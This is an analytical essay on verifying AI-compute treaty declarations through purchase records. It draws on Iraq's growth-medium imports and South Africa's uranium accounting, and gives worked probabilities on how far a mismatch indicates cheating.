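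China's armed forces publish many of their purchasing notices, so they leave a different kind of trace. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips in the military's public purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and the military had bought them through Chinese intermediaries. The centre later collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from 2023 and 2024.

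Some tender notices name chips that the United States had banned from export to China. Reuters reviewed tender documents in January 2024 and found that a military unit in Wuxi had sought three Nvidia A100s in October 2023 and one H100 in January 2024. The notices were heavily redacted, and Reuters could not find out who had won the contracts or what the chips were for.

These notices are good evidence that defence purchases can become public, even purchases of chips an adversary would want to know about, but much weaker evidence that a large secret cluster would. Even if all 97 chips had been A100s, Nvidia's fastest in 2020, they would equal only about 31 H100-equivalents. China's armed forces also decide which notices to publish, and they can buy chips for a secret project without publishing one.

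## How inspectors have used purchase records to test a state's declaration

A government can alter its own accounts much more easily than those of its foreign suppliers. In 1995, United Nations inspectors used suppliers' records to show that Iraq had bought far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Hospitals grow bacteria on this nutrient to identify infections, but a weapons programme can use it to grow anthrax. Within months Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme.

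The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission, which the Security Council set up after the 1991 Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. Their evidence came from outside Iraq rather than from an Iraqi clerk or buyer. The case is therefore a precedent for comparing purchases with a declaration, but not for relying on insiders to come forward.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq had declared only a small military research project with ten staff. But the United Nations (1995) reported in April that one of Iraq's purchasing agencies had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted them at least 190 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

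The packaging was also wrong for hospital use. Growth medium spoils soon after opening, so hospitals normally buy it in packages of a kilogram or less, but this medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had also bought only a few of the types that hospitals need, and these were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Some later accounts, including The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, give 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing, perhaps because they include purchases from other years.

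The import figures came largely from exporting countries and suppliers. Rolf Ekeus, who headed the commission, asked UN member states for their records of exports to Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*. In December 1994 the commission also wrote to a handful of governments to ask what they knew about sales of biological materials. JTA's *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998), which summarises a New York Times investigation, says Israel supplied documents on 10 tonnes of sales by the British company Oxoid. Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* names a Swiss company, Fluka Chemie, as the other supplier. Inspectors often questioned suppliers directly and cross-checked their answers, which exposed some of Iraq's middlemen and front companies.

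Iraq offered several explanations, and the United Nations found problems with all of them.

| Iraq's explanation | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Someone made a one-off mistake about quantities and package sizes | Iraq bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and inspectors found further supplies in large packages |
| The health ministry needed the medium | The ministry went on buying small amounts itself, including two types that the agency had just bought by the tonne |
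| Hospitals received the missing 17 tonnes, and rioters destroyed it after the war | Iraq said it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and it never resupplied the hospitals that had lost theirs |
| Delivery papers proved that a health ministry store had received it | Iraq admitted that officials had "recreated" the papers |

Inspectors might have accepted the first explanation if they had looked only at the 1988 order. They could reject it because they also had records of what Iraq bought before and after. An inspector who hears that a company ordered 300 spare chips by mistake should likewise ask for its other orders.

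### Why Iraq confessed

Visits to the suspected factory, Al Hakam, had not settled the matter. The plant, an hour from Baghdad, supposedly made animal feed and pesticide, but its equipment could also have been used to make weapons. A member of a team that went there in February 1995 told The Christian Science Monitor that some uncertainty remained.

On July 1 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. It made the admission partly because of the missing medium and partly because it badly wanted the UN to lift economic sanctions. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes weeks of bargaining in which Iraq offered to discuss the biological programme if the commission closed its other investigations. The purchase records gave inspectors a reason to withhold their approval, and the sanctions made that costly for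 Iraq. An AI agreement would need some comparable penalty for leaving a mismatch unexplained.

In August General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Inspectors, who had by then spent four years in Iraq, also obtained a large cache of documents, including procurement and financing records from Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment. These records included at least $100 million of purchases missing from a list that Iraq had said was complete.

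### What the missing medium could not prove

The import records were good evidence that Iraq had bought the medium, but they could not establish how much anthrax Iraq had made. Iraq's new figures after the July confession seemed to account for the missing tonnes, but the United Nations strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the figures to match. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), the commission reported that it could not draw up any balance for the biological programme because it had no firm figure for either side of the balance.

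Inspectors were still concerned about the medium before the 2003 invasion. They thought Iraq's latest declaration omitted enough of it to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, a chapter of Britain's official inquiry into the war.

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. The group's *Biological Warfare* concludes that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk agents. The group found no direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996. Its *Bulk BW Agents* reports one former worker's claim that about 550 kilograms of growth medium that Iraq had declared "lost" had been used to make undeclared anthrax, but the group could not confirm this.

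The missing medium was therefore strong evidence in 1995 of what Iraq had done before the Gulf War, but by 2003 it was only weak evidence of what Iraq still had. The chip balance has the same weakness. If a company received 1,000 chips that it never declared, an inspector cannot tell from the balance whether they are running in a basement or went to a scrap dealer without paperwork.

### South Africa's enriched uranium

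In South Africa, by contrast, inspectors had to decide whether a cooperative government had declared everything. The country signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in September 1991 and declared its stock of enriched uranium the following month. It had already dismantled six nuclear weapons and melted down the uranium in them, but it did not reveal this publicly until March 1993.

The IAEA compared South Africa's declared stock with what its plants could have produced since the 1970s. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-235, the form used in bombs. An enrichment plant divides the uranium into a product with a higher share of uranium-235 and waste with a lower share, so the uranium-235 in the two should add up to the amount in the original uranium. If someone had secretly removed bomb-grade uranium, the total would be too low.

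At first, the totals for both enrichment plants showed "apparent" discrepancies, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The likely reason is that managers thought the waste was worth very little and so had no proper system for measuring it, although it contained much of the uranium-235.

Inspectors therefore examined the first plant's operating records: its electricity consumption since 1980, the hours each part ran, and the registers of material going in and out. South Africa also gave them the yearly losses it had calculated for its own financial control, but the IAEA left those figures out of its evaluation because they were too uncertain. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of the originals went back to the mid-1970s. An interviewee in a training series from PNNL, a US government laboratory, called this "extremely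 fortunate".

By September 1993 the inspectors had examined many thousands of records and greatly reduced the first plant's discrepancy. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) calls it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output of highly enriched uranium was consistent with the declaration. The discrepancy at the second plant, which made fuel for power stations, was still unresolved. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went to the weapons programme, because officials had treated it as ordinary metal.

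In early 1993 the CIA's director said he had concerns about the accuracy of South Africa's declaration, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*. That October, Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that the country had about 731 kilograms of roughly 90% enriched uranium, enough for 12 simple bombs, and that enough for two more was unaccounted for. Because waste had been poorly measured for years, a gap of that size could not be ruled out from the paperwork alone.

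An AI agreement could have the same problem with old chips, because an asset manager may stop tracking them once the accountants have written them off. A treaty could require companies to keep records of their chips until inspectors have certified that the chips were destroyed.

### From a tip to an inspection

Under an AI agreement, a similar check could begin with a finance insider, such as an accounts clerk who learns that her company sent 125 servers, containing 1,000 H100s, to a warehouse missing from its compute declaration.

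A whistleblower would first need a safe way to report what she knows. Scher proposes secure channels, some of them anonymous, and suggests that offers of asylum could extend to her family. Whoever receives the tip should ask for the supplier, model, quantity, delivery date, address and, if she has them, serial numbers. They should also ask who else has seen the document, because if only three people have, inspectors could expose her by mentioning it.

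The treaty body could protect a company clerk who gave it a purchase record by finding the same purchase in another party's records. It might ask the supplier for all its sales to a dozen customers over a year, then question the company about the supplier's list. The clerk's document would stay in the office that received it. UN inspectors also kept the names of Iraq's suppliers secret. Hans Blix, who led the inspections in 2002, told reporters that suppliers would stop providing information if he published their names, according to the Los Angeles Times.

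Analysts would then compare the supplier's list with the treaty register and with customs data. Customs records could confirm the quantity, value and weight of an imported shipment, but they would not help if the company had bought the servers from a domestic warehouse. If the supplier's list showed no sale to the company, analysts should search for the delivery address and serial numbers in case a shell company had placed the order.

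Next, inspectors would normally ask the company to explain the mismatch. They should ask for particular documents and set a short deadline, because a long one would give the company time to forge papers or move equipment. A company could probably move 125 servers in a few lorries overnight. Iraq spent June to August 1991 cleaning up its biological weapons sites before the first biological inspectors arrived, according to the United Nations' *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003).

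If the tip names a building, inspectors should therefore arrive there before, or just as, the company receives its first questions. If it concerns only a suspicious payment, they have no site to inspect yet and would have to start with the questions.

The inspection could be modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher suggests similar inspections for AI but notes that no state has ever used the chemical version, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government that resisted. Inspectors at the warehouse would need to test the machines, because the Super Micro case allegedly involved dummy servers.

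Inspectors would also want to interview staff. Scher suggests that an interviewee's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. That would be dangerous for a clerk whose government was hiding chips. In Iraq, officials sat in on interviews and coughed or gestured to stop scientists from saying too much, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A lawyer chosen by the clerk would be a safer observer.

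### Access to the books

Existing proposals include many of the powers this process needs. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors demand chain-of-custody records for chips, interview people and carry out challenge inspections. Scher adds international search warrants for files and computers, and auditors who work full-time inside AI companies.

The draft treaty omits an explicit, routine right to read a company's books. It gives inspectors access to records, but a company could argue that this means records about chips and not its general ledger, bank statements or loan agreements. None of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue is specifically about company accounts. A search warrant might cover them, but inspectors would first have to persuade a judge that they had grounds for suspicion, and they might need the books to find those grounds.

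A treaty could specify the documents inspectors would need. For owned chips, these would be purchase orders, goods receipts, invoices and the asset register. For rented chips, they would be contracts and detailed bills. Inspectors would also need a list of the company's loans and guarantees, because a shell company's chips would not appear in the other documents.

Companies would object, with some reason, that showing inspectors their purchase records exposes trade secrets. Invoices reveal discounts that a supplier may have promised to keep confidential, and orders reveal expansion plans. A government might also fear that inspectors from a rival state would pass the information to their own companies. The United Nations recognised that data about Iraq's imports was commercially sensitive. South Africa refused to show the IAEA the shipping papers for some imported uranium, to protect its suppliers,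 and the agency finished its first report without the papers.

Blacking out the prices would answer much of this objection. Inspectors could still see the model, number, serial numbers and delivery address of the chips. If the declaration were honest, most of this would already be on the treaty register, so the company would reveal little more than its suppliers and delivery dates. Inspectors would lose little as well, because a count of chips is far more accurate than an estimate from prices.

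This would not work for a $31 million loan to a shell company, because the loan agreement may not mention chips. For such records, the company and the treaty body could agree on an independent auditor, who would read everything and report only whether the purchases matched the declaration and, if not, how many chips they differed by. Scher suggests a similar approach for software, in which an AI system would screen a company's code and tell inspectors only about possible violations.

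To avoid a "friendly" auditor like the one alleged in the Super Micro case, the treaty body should pick the auditor from a list the company has already accepted, and pay the fee itself.

### How likely a mismatch is to mean cheating

If cheating were rare, most mismatches, even well-documented ones, would come from honest declarations. Suppose 1 in 100 declarations is false, and checking purchase records reveals a mismatch in 60% of false declarations and 10% of honest ones. These percentages are invented, since nobody has run such a check on real compute declarations.

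Out of 10,000 declarations, 100 would be false and 9,900 honest. The check would find a mismatch in 60 of the false ones and 990 of the honest ones. The chance that a declaration with a mismatch is false would then be:

60 ÷ (60 + 990) = 5.7%

A second check with the same error rates would help considerably if it were independent of the first, meaning that an innocent mismatch in one did not make an innocent mismatch in the other more likely.

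| Mismatches found | False declarations | Honest declarations | Chance that the declaration is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |
| Two, independent | 36 | 99 | 27% |
| Three, independent | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Inspectors who waited for a second mismatch would have only 135 companies to visit instead of 1,050, but they would miss 64 of the 100 false declarations. A treaty body could avoid much of that trade-off by responding to a first mismatch with a cheap request for documents. If honest companies could document their explanation 90% of the time, and cheats could fake the documents half the time, 99 honest declarations and 30 false ones would remain suspect, so 23% of the suspect declarations would be false.

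The size of the mismatch matters too. An honest company's declaration might easily be off by 20 chips, but it would rarely be off by half the company's stock. If only 1 in 1,000 honest declarations had a mismatch that large, and 60% of false ones did, one such mismatch would mean an 86% chance of cheating. Iraq's growth medium was closer to this case, since few honest health ministries would have a 190-year supply.

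Two people who report a mismatch from the same ledger may be repeating a single error. If an asset manager typed 300 chips instead of 30, an accounts clerk and an internal auditor would both find the same mismatch. Their agreement makes it less likely that one of them misread the ledger or invented the story, but it is not evidence against a typing error. If the second reader always finds what the first one found, the second report leaves the chance of cheating at 5.7%.

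Separate records can also share an innocent cause. If a company is late updating its declaration, its purchase orders and its electricity bill will both be too high for the declared number of chips. If, after a first mismatch, a second one turned up in 80% of false declarations and 50% of honest ones, it would raise the chance of cheating only to about 9%. Before counting a second mismatch as new evidence, an inspector should ask whether the company's explanation for the first would also account for it.

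Iraq's excuse relied on a shared cause of this kind, a single ordering mistake that could explain both the huge quantity and the oversized drums. Further purchases in 1989 and 1990 made the excuse much less believable, because a mistake in an order for hospital supplies could not explain them. The same agency had bought four machines for filling containers and a dryer that could produce particles of a size suited to biological weapons but not to the pesticide Iraq said it was making.
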